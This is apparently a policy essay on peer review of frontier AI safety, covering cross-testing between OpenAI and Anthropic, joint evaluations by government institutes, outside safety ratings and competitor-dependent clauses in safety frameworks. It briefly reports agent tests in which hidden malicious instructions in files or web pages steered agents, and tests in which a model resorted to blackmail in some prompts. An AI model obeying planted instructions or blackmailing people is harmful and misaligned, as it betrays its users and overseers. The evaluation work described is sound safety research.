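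There was also little pressure on either company to answer the other's questions. If Anthropic had asked why OpenAI thought GPT-4.1 was safe enough to keep selling, OpenAI would have had no obligation to reply, although it wrote that it was critical for developers to "hold each other accountable". The companies did exchange results before publication to avoid serious misunderstandings, which gave each a chance to correct the other.

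Bowman and colleagues expected closely coordinated exercises to remain a small part of Anthropic's safety testing, because these exercises take a lot of organising and require testers to work with unfamiliar models. They thought publishing the tests would be easier to extend to other developers. That is probably right for comparing models, but reviewers can't use a published test to question a developer about its reasons, and a developer can train its models to pass the test.

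### The pact that nobody has confirmed

In September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* reported that the two companies had negotiated a more formal arrangement. *오픈AI-앤트로픽, '서로 AI 모델 검증' 협약 추진*, an account of that story by the South Korean broadcaster SBS, says the companies and their lawyers had worked earlier in the year on a legally binding contract to look for weaknesses and hidden dangers in each other's models. Each would get API access to the other's commercial models and agree not to keep the other's data.

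OpenAI and Anthropic don't appear to have signed the cross-testing deal, though nobody has publicly ruled that out. A person familiar with the talks said it was unclear whether they had concluded the deal before July, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Both companies declined to comment. *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow* (Rai, 2026) described the talks as continuing and the terms as open to change. *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026) claimed that the companies had dropped the deal after it reached the contracts stage. The other reports don't support that claim, which Ehsan made on an investment site three days after the story broke.

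Even a signed contract would have had limited effect. Wallstreetcn's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, a Chinese financial news item, adds that the access excluded unreleased models. A rival could therefore have found a problem only after the developer had judged the model safe enough to release. The promise not to keep data is understandable between competitors, but depending on its wording, it could leave a tester without the transcripts needed to defend a disputed finding.

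Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, went further that month and proposed that rival developers check one another's models before release, in a kind of peer review. SBS reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had worried that cooperation between leading developers might break competition law. On 20 September, paying subscribers brought a competition lawsuit over his call for developers to coordinate the pace of AI development. Testing a rival's model is very different from agreeing to slow down together, but a cautious lawyer might still want a regulator's approval first.

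### What the government institutes tested together

Government institutes don't sell models, so they avoid some of these problems. In late 2024 the US and UK institutes tested OpenAI's o1 together. According to NIST, the American standards agency that housed the US institute, staff at both had access for a limited period and gave OpenAI their findings before the model's public release. The institutes ran "separate but complementary tests", which is a sensible way to cover more ground in a short time. But two testers have to run the same test to find out whether their results agree.

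A larger group of institutes has tried to do this. It began in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) counts three published joint exercises. The US, UK and Singaporean institutes ran a pilot in November 2024. An exercise on languages and cybersecurity followed in February 2025, and one on AI agents in July 2025. The United States didn't take part in the July exercise. The paper, dated November 2026, found no later published exercise.

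The language exercise examined how well safeguards worked in languages including Cantonese, Farsi, Kiswahili, Malay and Telugu. It covered both the models' refusals and the reliability of the evaluators. The participants describe the exercise in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026).

The agent exercise went on to test models that could use tools, such as a program for sending email. The institutes wanted to learn how to test agents, and *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) states that test results and model capabilities were not the main focus. The report calls its models A, B and so on, which suits that purpose but prevents readers from using it to compare developers.

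In one half of the exercise, Singapore led tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. The institutes prepared 156 tasks in English and translated them into Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. Some tasks were openly harmful requests. Others were innocent requests that led the agent to a file or web page containing a hidden malicious instruction, or left out information the agent needed to act safely.

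Model A, the larger of the two agents, behaved safely in about 33% to 57% of tasks, depending on the language, and Model B in about 14% to 35%. The best results in the earlier conversational exercise were about 99%. Seah and colleagues think that agents may be harder to make safe than chatbots, though the models, topics and amounts of data also differed between the exercises. Some failures could also be harmless, because an agent failed an innocent task if it refused or couldn't use the tools.

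### Would two institutes get the same result?

The network's published findings don't clearly show what joint testing compares. For the fraud and leakage tests, Singapore ran the main test and sent the results to the other institutes to mark. A difference between the Korean and French results could therefore come from the model, the translation or the people who marked them.

Seah and colleagues found that markers disagreed about what was harmful, and that some marked cases "not applicable" more readily than others. This can change a score considerably, because the score is the number of passes divided by the total number of tasks, including those marked "not applicable". For example, two markers might agree on 60 passes and 66 failures among 156 tasks and find the other 30 unclear. If the first counts half the unclear cases as passes, the model scores 48%. If the second marks them all "not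 applicable", it scores 38%. Three institutes checked Singapore's marking of the English tasks, which was a useful safeguard, but it doesn't show how the markers of the other languages would have compared with one another.

The exercise also measured how often two AI judges disagreed with the human markers. One judge disagreed in 15% to 36% of cases, depending on the language, and the other in 23% to 41%. The judges were usually more lenient than the markers. For example, when an agent began a malicious task and then paused to ask a question, the markers called it a failure, but some judges passed it because the agent hadn't finished. In Mandarin Chinese, both judges were stricter than the markers. Switching from human markers to an AI judge could therefore raise a model's score in one language and lower it in another.

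The other half of the exercise, which the UK led, came closer to comparing institutes. The UK institute, the EU AI Office and Australia ran hacking tests on two openly available models. They used two sets of tasks, Intercode and a version of Cybench written by the US centre, although the United States wasn't taking part. They began with the same settings to make sure their systems were consistent, and then each institute varied different settings. The preferred statistical analysis accounts for the settings, the models and the tasks, but has no term for which institute ran the test, so it can't estimate how much the institutes differed.

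Changing the agent's instructions or taking away one of its tools had no significant effect. The choice of task set mattered most, and Cybench was much harder for both models. This is fairly reassuring for two laboratories that run the same tasks with slightly different settings, but less so for two developers that each choose their own tasks.

Using the same temperature for both models, the setting that controls how random a model's output is, didn't guarantee a fair test either. Raising it made Model E worse but had little effect on Model F, probably because other settings limited Model F's randomness. Chance also affected the results. On 45 of the 79 Intercode tasks, Model F succeeded in some attempts and failed in others, so a single attempt is weak evidence of whether it can do a particular task. The uncertainty fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off, so five attempts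 is a useful rule of thumb for other testers.

### Guidance for testers

In 2026 the network completed its first best-practice guidance, written for independent evaluators. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the guidance explains how to define a test's purpose, choose suitable tasks, keep settings and scoring comparable, and bring out a model's full ability, as well as what to record. Testers who followed it would be less likely to misread gaps like those in the 2025 exercises.

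The guidance is the closest that joint testing has come to revising a common standard. But the standard covers only how to test a model, not what results would justify releasing one. It also consists of recommendations, which developers and evaluators can ignore.

Members of the network also published short papers on unresolved questions, and two of the papers bear on peer review. Canada's institute argues for being as open as possible about methods while withholding material such as dangerous biological data and details of jailbreaks. France's institute recommends that testers with limited resources first establish which decision a test will inform and which results would change that decision. A developer that published this information would be explaining part of its safety case.

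### Who decides which models an institute can test?

However good its methods, an institute needs access to a model to test it. Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 without giving the UK AI Security Institute access beforehand. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reports that this was the first time the institute had been left out of pre-release testing of an Anthropic model. The institute's director wrote to a parliamentary committee chair that Anthropic had said no organisation outside the United States had access. The institute did test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

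Later that month, the news site Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share new models with the UK institute until American authorities had tested them. The reported request covered Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. A senior American official told Politico that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. When ITPro published its story, neither company had confirmed the request to the site.

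On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its restriction, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The next day Kanishka Narayan, the UK's AI minister, confirmed that the institute was testing the latest generation of models. The Indian Express reports that he named only one, Google's Gemini 4 Argon. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* reports that he had lobbied for the change. Asked whether the change would last, he said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

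He was right to be careful, because the institute tests models under voluntary agreements that a company or a foreign government can interrupt, as events in September showed. For a few weeks the institute had pre-release results for a leading OpenAI model but not for its Anthropic rival, so it couldn't have compared the two before both were on the market. Such gaps aren't random, because the people who decide on access may have an interest in the result. If only the US centre tests a model, nobody else can check the centre's methods either.

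What testers can learn also depends on the kind of access they have. A tester with only an API can observe what a model does, but usually has to guess why. In 2025 Bowman and colleagues had to leave out tests that depended on reading a model's private reasoning, and they left out OpenAI's o3-pro because it didn't work with the interface that their tools best supported. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI began to admit embedded evaluators in late 2026, who should be able to see more.

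### What a test result adds to a safety case

A joint test adds to the evidence in a safety case. It can confirm or contradict the developer's own results, and a result from a rival or a government institute is stronger evidence than another test by the developer. A joint test can also supply a defeater, which is a reason to doubt a claim in the safety case.

Suppose OpenAI had written a safety case for GPT-4.1 in 2025 that relied on the model's training to refuse harmful requests. Anthropic's finding that a simple request was often enough to get the model to comply would have been a serious defeater. OpenAI might have replied that filters outside the model would stop those requests. That could be a good answer, but the exercise couldn't test it properly because the companies had relaxed some of those filters. Only someone who had read the argument would have known to test the filters next.

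Joint testing leaves the other parts of the safety case unreviewed. The exercise couldn't show how likely a disaster was, because both companies chose not to consider how often their scenarios would occur in the real world. Bowman and colleagues thought their blackmail tests were best read as proof that a model *can* resort to blackmail for some prompts, so the 9% for o3 isn't the chance that it will blackmail a customer. The same figure might be tolerable in a model that only summarises documents but alarming in one that runs a company's email. Whether it is tolerable therefore depends on the scope of the safety case, which the testers never saw.

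Repeating a test doesn't justify the threshold either. If Birch also gets 31% on Alder's pathogen test, both companies can be more confident in that result. But if Alder has given Birch only API access, Birch has no reason to ask about the 40% threshold.

If OpenAI and Anthropic repeat the exercise, they could fix part of this with fairly little work. Before testing starts, each could give the other the part of its safety argument that the tests bear on, and state which results would make it change its safeguards. The tester would then know what to attack, and the developer would find it harder to dismiss a bad result afterwards.

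## What do outside ratings measure, and do developers respond?

Outside raters rarely see a developer's private files, but they read its published thresholds. They can ask, for example, why Alder, one of the two invented developers, set the limit on its pathogen test at 40%. Unlike the Frontier Model Forum, they also name the companies they think do badly.

The best-known rating is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The index gives letter grades to nine companies and comes out about twice a year. SaferAI, a French risk-management non-profit, gives percentage scores to safety frameworks. Its staff also produced the most detailed academic scoring, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), which covers twelve companies.

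### How raters arrive at a score

The Future of Life Institute divides its 37 indicators among six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance, and information sharing. Its staff collect the evidence, and outside experts then grade each company in the domains they know. Each expert decides how much weight to give each indicator within a domain. The institute averages the experts' grades for each domain, then averages the six domain grades with equal weight.

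SaferAI published its first ratings in October 2024, using a scale from 0 to 5. *Some Top AI Labs Have 'Very Weak' Risk Management, Study Finds* reported that xAI scored zero, the lowest of six companies. SaferAI then considered all public documents, including system cards and research papers. By mid-2025 it was scoring only the text of frameworks, using 65 criteria and a scale from 0 to 100%. Five companies scored between 18% (xAI) and 35% (Anthropic). The Future of Life Institute dates SaferAI's latest update to July 2026.

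Stelling and colleagues also used 65 criteria. These cover four dimensions, each worth a quarter of the total:

- **Risk identification:** how a company finds dangers, including ones nobody has described yet.
- **Risk analysis and evaluation:** how much risk it accepts, and which measurements would tell it that a model is near the limit.
- **Risk treatment:** what safeguards it promises, and how it will check that they work.
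- **Risk governance:** who decides, who may object, and who audits.

For every score, Stelling and colleagues published a quotation from the framework, their reasoning and a suggested improvement. They scored firm promises higher than phrases such as "we may consider".

| | Future of Life Institute, July 2026 | Stelling and colleagues, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | nine | twelve |
| Weights | chosen by each grader within a domain; domains count equally | fixed for every criterion; dimensions count equally |
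| Evidence | public documents, news reports, test results and a 35-question survey | the text of each company's framework |
| Graders | seven outside experts, whose individual grades are confidential | two SaferAI researchers, with two more checking |
| Range | 0.33 (Mistral, F) to 2.66 (Anthropic, C+), where A+ is 4.3 | 8% (Cohere) to 34% (Anthropic) |
| Missing information | each grader decides | 0% for anything the framework doesn't mention |

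Letting graders decide how to treat missing information produces odd results. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud have published no safety framework but got a D- for frameworks, partly because they have safety teams. xAI, which has published one, got only a slightly higher grade, a D. On whistleblowing, some graders found little to evaluate at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others noted that nobody had reported retaliation there.

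In 2024 Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung proposed another scheme, a rubric with seven criteria graded from A to F. The criteria cover whether a framework would work if the company followed it, whether the company is likely to follow it, and whether outsiders can check. Graders could apply the rubric through surveys, rounds of structured expert discussion, or audits. Stelling and colleagues point out that Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung didn't use it to grade any company, so there are no results to compare.

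These ratings are less independent of one another than they look. The Future of Life Institute takes its framework indicators and some of its evidence from SaferAI, but has its own experts do the grading. If all the raters agree that a framework is weak, that may be partly because they used the same checklist.

### Do raters check the text, the practice or the argument?

A rater could check whether Alder's framework states a numerical threshold, whether Alder added the promised safeguards when a model scored 43%, above the 40% threshold, or whether 40% was a sensible threshold. The first check concerns the text of the framework, the second Alder's adherence to it, and the third the quality of Alder's safety argument.

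Stelling and colleagues check the text of companies' frameworks. They acknowledge that a company could score well with a threshold set too high to catch a dangerous model, or with auditors who lack the expertise for the job. They also note that their method would miss poor adherence, such as when xAI promised in its framework to share evaluation results and then released Grok 4 without a model card (a short form of system card).

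The Future of Life Institute also looks at what companies do in practice. Its risk assessment domain covers tests that companies have run, and its graders compared whistleblowing policies with what happened to employees who spoke up. They found that the record didn't match the policy at Meta, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Alibaba. But the institute can't verify what companies say about themselves and has to assume that their official reports are truthful.

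Neither rating assesses an actual safety case. Stelling and colleagues mention safety cases as one kind of "assurance process" that a framework might promise, so a company could earn marks for promising to write one, even if the safety case turned out to be bad. In the July edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), one grader complained that the reasoning linking a test to a risk "is usually absent" from developers' reports. That criticism concerns the developers' arguments, but the letter grade combined it with everything else.

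The closest thing to a rating of arguments is probably AISafetyClaims.org, a website by the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman that tracks companies' safety claims. According to the Future of Life Institute, he last updated it in September 2025, before Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6.2 Astra was released.

SaferAI's ratings also give little weight to stating how much risk is acceptable, which a safety case can't do without. In the weighting shown in the Future of Life Institute's *Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), the criteria for defining that amount make up 80% of a group worth 35% of one dimension, and that dimension is a quarter of the total, so the criteria are worth 7 points out of 100. A company could therefore score 93% without saying how likely a disaster it would accept.

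### Why did Meta beat Google DeepMind in one rating?

In December 2025 both groups had fresh results. For five large developers, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) and Stelling and colleagues produced these scores:

| | Safety Index, overall | Safety Index, frameworks only | Stelling and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 | C+ | 34% |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | C+ | 33% |
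| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | C+ | 20% |
| xAI | 1.17 | D+ | 16% |
| Meta | 1.10 | D+ | 21% |

The two ratings agree on Anthropic and OpenAI but differ on Meta, which came last of the five in the index and third in the scoring by Stelling and colleagues. Stelling and colleagues explain that they counted only explicit commitments in frameworks, while other raters also considered things like safety research and model cards. Meta's framework described how the company models threats and what it will monitor after release, while Google DeepMind's relied more on phrases like "may be updated if deemed necessary".

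This explains the overall rankings but not the middle column, where the institute's graders put Google DeepMind a full letter grade ahead on frameworks alone. The graders may have given Google DeepMind credit for what they knew about its practice, or they may have given less weight to the word "may". Outsiders can't tell which, because individual grades are confidential. By July 2026 both companies had revised their frameworks, and the gap had shrunk to a C against a C-.

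The percentages for Meta and Google DeepMind are also close enough that a modest change in weights reverses their order. The table uses the published scores for each dimension. The alternative weighting doubles the weight of risk treatment relative to the other dimensions, which someone might do if they think safeguards matter more than plans for choosing them.

| | Meta | Google DeepMind | Equal weights | Alternative weights |
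|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 23% | 22% | 25% | 20% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 27% | 21% | 25% | 20% |
| Risk treatment | 20% | 27% | 25% | 40% |
| Risk governance | 15% | 11% | 25% | 20% |
| **Total with equal weights** | **21.25%** | **20.25%** | | |
| **Total with alternative weights** | **21.0%** | **21.6%** | | |

Google DeepMind moves ahead if risk treatment counts for more than about 34% and the other three dimensions share the rest equally. First place depends just as much on the weights. Anthropic leads OpenAI only because of its governance score, and OpenAI would rank first if governance counted for less than about 19%.

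Google DeepMind got a higher grade than Meta in all six domains of the July 2026 index, so changing the domain weights can't reverse their order. It depends on how the experts graded each domain.

### How much can a score move by itself?

Before crediting a rating with an improvement, we need to know how much scores change when nothing else does. The Future of Life Institute gave OpenAI a C for its Preparedness Framework in July 2025 and a C+ in December, although, according to the institute, OpenAI had last updated the framework in April.

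The percentages also vary between ratings. In July 2025, SaferAI gave OpenAI 27% for risk identification, as listed in the Future of Life Institute's *Risk Identification* (2025), and 34% for risk analysis. A few months later, Stelling and colleagues gave it 32% and 28%. Both sets of scores presumably describe the same text, since Semafor reported that SaferAI had reviewed frameworks published that year. If so, a second marking by the same organisation can change a dimension's score by five or six points. Some of these changes cancel out in the total, but a one-point difference between two companies means very little.

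DeepSeek's overall grade has moved the most. It scored 0.37 in July 2025, 1.02 in December 2025 and 0.47 in July 2026, and it had no safety framework at any point. Some of this may reflect real changes in what DeepSeek disclosed, but a rise of 0.65 followed by a fall of 0.55 looks more like unstable grading. This is a reason for caution about smaller changes, such as the 0.03 drop that took OpenAI from C+ to C in July 2026.

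Changes in method make it harder to compare scores over longer periods. Tom's Guide's *Meta gets an F in first AI safety scorecard* lists 42 indicators in the first edition, when Anthropic scored 2.13. By July 2025 the institute was using 33 indicators, and Anthropic scored 2.64. Anthropic's score has stayed within 0.03 of that since. Anthropic may have improved in early 2025, but its biggest gain came in the edition that changed the indicators most.

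SaferAI's change of method could have lowered the scores of Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Both scored lower in mid-2025 than in October 2024, but by then SaferAI had stopped counting system cards and research, which both companies publish in quantity.

### Have developers changed anything?

Some companies reply to raters. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) reported that five leading companies had taken part in the Future of Life Institute's survey. In 2026, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai answered. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI didn't, though xAI had answered every earlier survey. The survey covers outside testing, internal use of models and whistleblowing, so the answers give outsiders some facts they wouldn't otherwise have.

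Companies also reply partly because of the scoring. Whether a company answered the survey is one of the ten indicators in the information sharing domain, so a company can help its grade just by replying.

Mistral disputed its grade after coming last in July 2026, telling the news agency AFP that the index's method didn't suit its way of developing models, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. Mistral releases open models, which users can download and modify. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, replied that his staff had contacted Mistral "many, many times" and that the company hadn't answered the survey.

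Mistral has a point in principle, because a company that hands over its model can't rely on monitoring how people use it. A scale built around closed models could penalise a company for lacking a safeguard it couldn't use. But Mistral had promised at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul to publish a safety framework, and it still hadn't done so. It could have used that framework to explain how to make an open model safe.

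No developer appears to have said that it changed its framework because of a rating. The closest case is the Emirati company G42, whose framework SaferAI helped to write. SaferAI's advice may well have improved the framework, but it came before the framework was published and rated. SaferAI staff then rated the framework in the study by Stelling and colleagues, which ranked it third of the twelve and disclosed SaferAI's role in writing it.

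Meta is the best candidate for an improvement that a rating might have caused. Its score in the index rose from 1.10 to 1.32 between December 2025 and July 2026, and it moved from sixth place to fourth. There are several possible explanations:

- **A change of method.** The institute added two indicators, but both went into current harms, where Meta's grade *fell* from D+ to D-. They can't explain the rise. The institute also added a grader, who might.
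- **A better framework.** Meta published a new version in April 2026, and graders praised its threat modelling. Its framework grade went from D+ to C-.
- **New law.** The Future of Life Institute itself says that Meta and four other companies published fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached.
- **New management.** Graders noticed a change in Meta's attitude to risk after a reshuffle of its leadership.
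- **Chance.** The rise of 0.22 is about a third of DeepSeek's unexplained rise the year before.

The new framework probably accounts for part of the rise, and the law is a more likely reason for the framework than a bad grade. California can fine a company for breaking its own framework, while the institute can only give it a failing grade. The rating may still have helped someone at Meta persuade colleagues, but there is no public evidence of that.

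Other evidence suggests that ratings have had little effect. The institute's graders have complained about vague thresholds for several editions, and most thresholds still have no numbers. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports the institute's finding that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development. Three of those four are the index's top performers. Vishwarupe and colleagues also report that AI companies averaged only 40 out of 100 on a separate transparency rating in 2025, and that flagship developers' scores fell by about nine points in a year.

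The case for ratings can draw on more than companies' admissions that a bad grade made them change. Stelling and colleagues cite research suggesting that organisations often respond to public evaluation, especially when their reputation affects recruitment or relations with regulators. AI developers compete fiercely for researchers, some of whom care about safety. But if nearly every company gets a poor grade, a researcher worried about safety can't do much better by moving to another one.

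### The objections and the raters' answers

Critics can object that raters see only what companies choose to publish. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, call assessments from public information "valuable but insufficient" and want auditors to have access to private information. The public record rarely gives the exact conditions of a test or shows whether a company softened or withheld a bad result.

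The raters largely agree. Two SaferAI researchers who worked on the twelve-company scoring contributed to *Frontier AI Auditing*, as did one of the institute's graders. In 2024 SaferAI's founder, Siméon Campos, said in *Some Top AI Labs Have 'Very Weak' Risk Management, Study Finds* that the ratings were meant to "fill a hole" until governments did their own assessments. That is a reasonable defence of publishing ratings, provided readers don't mistake them for audits.

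Better drafting also raises a framework's rating. If Alder's lawyers changed every "may" in its framework to "will", its score would rise even if nobody at Alder did anything differently. Stelling and colleagues accept that companies might make strong promises just to protect their reputation. They argue that outsiders can hold a company to a firm promise, and that the resulting legal exposure is one reason to want such promises.

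This works only if somebody enforces the promises. But a company that risks a fine for breaking its framework has a reason to promise less. Alder's lawyers would probably put the "may" back, giving up a few rating points to avoid the risk of a million-dollar fine.

Choosing criteria and weights depends on values as well as evidence. One of the institute's information-sharing indicators is whether a company endorsed a 2025 call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it would be safe and controllable. Reasonable people support that call, but a developer could oppose it and still handle its current models carefully, so the grade partly measures agreement with a policy.

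SaferAI's criteria look more neutral because they come from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. But *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds no stable scientific consensus on managing frontier AI risk, and warns that emerging AI practices often don't fit established risk management. For example, most companies scored 0% on SaferAI's criterion for having a dedicated executive risk officer. Nobody has shown that AI companies with such an officer have fewer accidents, although having one sounds like a good idea.

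Stelling and colleagues reply that their scale is deliberately aspirational, because regulators and investors may expect AI companies to give the same assurance as other dangerous industries. They also publish their weights and reasons, so anyone who disagrees can recalculate the result. The Future of Life Institute publishes its evidence but not its graders' individual marks or weights. It says there is a tension between letting experts use their judgement and keeping them consistent.

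### Could a rating become peer review?

The ratings meet one of the five conditions for peer review fairly well, at least for frameworks. Stelling and colleagues ask the same 65 questions about every framework and quote the answers, which makes the companies' accounts much easier to compare. Their work is less useful for comparing safety cases, because a framework describes what a company will do with future models in general.

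The other conditions are harder for outsiders to meet. The raters set the goal themselves, so a developer can say, as Mistral did, that it never shared that goal. The graders are competent, and several are leading researchers, but they can't see the evidence behind a developer's claims. Companies don't have to answer them, and four of the nine in the 2026 index didn't. The Future of Life Institute says it wants to create "reputational pressure", which can be useful but leaves each company to decide what its grade means.

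No rating obliges anyone to revise a standard, but one result from Stelling and colleagues could help somebody who wanted to. For each criterion, they took the highest score that any of the twelve companies had achieved, then added these scores using their normal weights. A company that adopted the highest-scoring provisions for every criterion would score 51%, nearly three times the median of 18%. In governance it would score 75%, compared with a median of 20%.

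Dorf and Sabel want comparisons to reveal gaps like this, and a regulator could turn the best existing provisions into one of their rolling standards. It would first have to check that the provisions work. The highest-scoring text may come from the company with the best lawyers, and safeguards that make sense in Alder's framework may not suit Birch, the other invented developer. Governance would be the easiest place to start, because a rule about who can stop a release depends less on how the model works. Risk analysis would be the hardest, because even the best provisions from all twelve companies combined score only 28%, so companies that copied one another would still score low.

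## Does watching rivals raise or lower a developer's own rules?

Most large developers now promise the same basic kinds of safeguard, partly because they have read one another's frameworks. But OpenAI and Anthropic have also written rival clauses, which let a developer change its safeguards in response to a competitor's actions. Comparison can therefore raise or lower a developer's rules. Practices that are easy to adopt have tended to spread, while Anthropic's most demanding promise, to stop building a model until it is safe, depends on what its rivals do.

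### How the frameworks came to look alike

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea of a safety framework in 2023, and Anthropic piloted the first one that September. A month later the UK government, which was about to host an AI safety summit, asked leading developers to publish their safety policies. To help readers compare these policies, the government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) listed nine practices that developers had adopted or researchers were considering.

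The first, "responsible capability scaling", amounted to having a safety framework and preparing to pause if the promised safeguards weren't ready. Anthropic had just published a policy of this kind, so the government was probably helping to spread one company's practice, though it said it wasn't requiring any combination of practices.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks, and four more joined later. METR compared three frameworks that August. By December 2025, in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), it had twelve to compare:

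| What the framework includes | Frameworks, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Safeguards for released models | 12 |
| Some form of oversight | 12 |
| Plans to update the framework | 12 |
| Protection against theft of the model | 11 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| When or how often to test | 9 |
| Conditions for halting a release | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Testing that brings out a model's full ability | 7 |

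METR counted whether an element was present, not how demanding it was. For example, it counted an intention to set up oversight as oversight. Five developers didn't promise to bring out a model's full ability in tests. This is a serious gap because a developer that tests a model badly may wrongly conclude that the model is below a threshold.

In METR's list, eleven frameworks covered biological weapons and eleven covered hacking, but only six covered AI that automates AI research. The wording of some thresholds is also similar. For example, one of G42's thresholds concerns someone with "only introductory biology experience", much like the lower weapons thresholds at Anthropic and OpenAI.

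Other ideas hardly spread. The UK government suggested tying thresholds to specific observations, so that different people with the same information would agree on whether a model had crossed one. METR found that xAI and Magic, which builds coding models, relied heavily on numerical benchmarks, unlike most of the other developers. The government also listed sharing risk assessments with other AI companies, which isn't among the common elements METR identified.

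### Imitation or legal pressure?

The early resemblance can't be due to the main laws on frontier AI. California's SB 53, which requires large developers to publish and follow a framework, and the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI both date from 2025. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research centre GovAI, describes developers' frameworks as a foundation for the laws.

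Anthropic claims that its policy prompted OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar ones, according to MarketNews' *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), a Russian summary of a company announcement. The timing is consistent with this claim, but METR was promoting the idea at the same time and the British government was asking for policies, so the two companies might have written frameworks anyway.

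Since 2025 it has been harder to separate the influence of rivals from that of the law. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for developers, marks which passages come from the EU's code, which from SB 53 and which from neither. Somebody could mark up real frameworks in the same way, but many passages would match both a law and an earlier framework. SB 53 also tells developers to describe how they incorporate "industry-consensus best practices", so a company may copy its rivals to obey the law.

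In one clearer case, new laws probably led OpenAI to cover more risks after Google DeepMind's example had not. In METR's December 2025 list, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covered biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, while Google DeepMind's framework already covered harmful manipulation and misalignment as well. The Frontier Governance Framework that OpenAI (2026) published for the new laws in May covers harmful manipulation and loss of control. Both are among the four risks that METR's template, following the EU's code, always includes for analysis.

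A weaker practice may also spread between developers through separate legal documents. thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* lists complaints by the policy advocate Nathan Calvin, who says that Anthropic was the first company to supplement its main policy with a weaker compliance framework that has no binding provisions on using models internally. OpenAI may have followed Anthropic's example, or the two companies' lawyers may have arrived at the same approach independently by reading the same statute.

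### Rules that depend on competitors

Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI must sufficiently reduce the risk from a model that reaches the High threshold before releasing it. A model that reaches Critical needs safeguards even during development. When OpenAI revised the framework in April 2025, it added that if a competitor "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, we may adjust our requirements."

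OpenAI attached four conditions to the adjustment. It would first confirm that the risks had really changed, and it would acknowledge the adjustment publicly. It would also assess that the change didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the competitor's. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism at the time.

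These conditions are worth having, but OpenAI judges for itself whether it has met them, and it promises to acknowledge a change but not to publish the evidence for it. "Overall risk" is also a weak test, because once a rival has released a dangerous model, almost any adjustment by OpenAI could look small beside the existing danger.

OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, much of which dates from 2023, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still linked to the April 2025 revision when it classified the Astra model as Critical. No finished rewrite appears to have been published by early December, so the clause is probably still in force, but OpenAI doesn't appear to have announced any adjustment under it.

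Anthropic changed its rules more. According to GovAI, the first version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* committed the company to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. Version 2.2, from May 2025, allowed Anthropic to release a model only if it was far enough below the danger thresholds or the required safeguards were in place. Anthropic (2026) announced a complete rewrite of the policy in February.

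The latest version appears to be 3.4, which took effect on 8 July. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company separates what it plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. It writes of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". For known chemical and biological weapons, it still plans to maintain or improve its current protections whatever anyone else does. It then adds three promises that depend on competitors:

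| Situation | What Anthropic promises | Will it delay a model? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, or soon will, and clearly no competitor is close | a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
| All competitors with such models can make strong safety arguments | to match or exceed their overall reduction of risk | Yes |
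| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

Anthropic would call a model "highly capable" if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubled in speed and automated research was a plausible cause.

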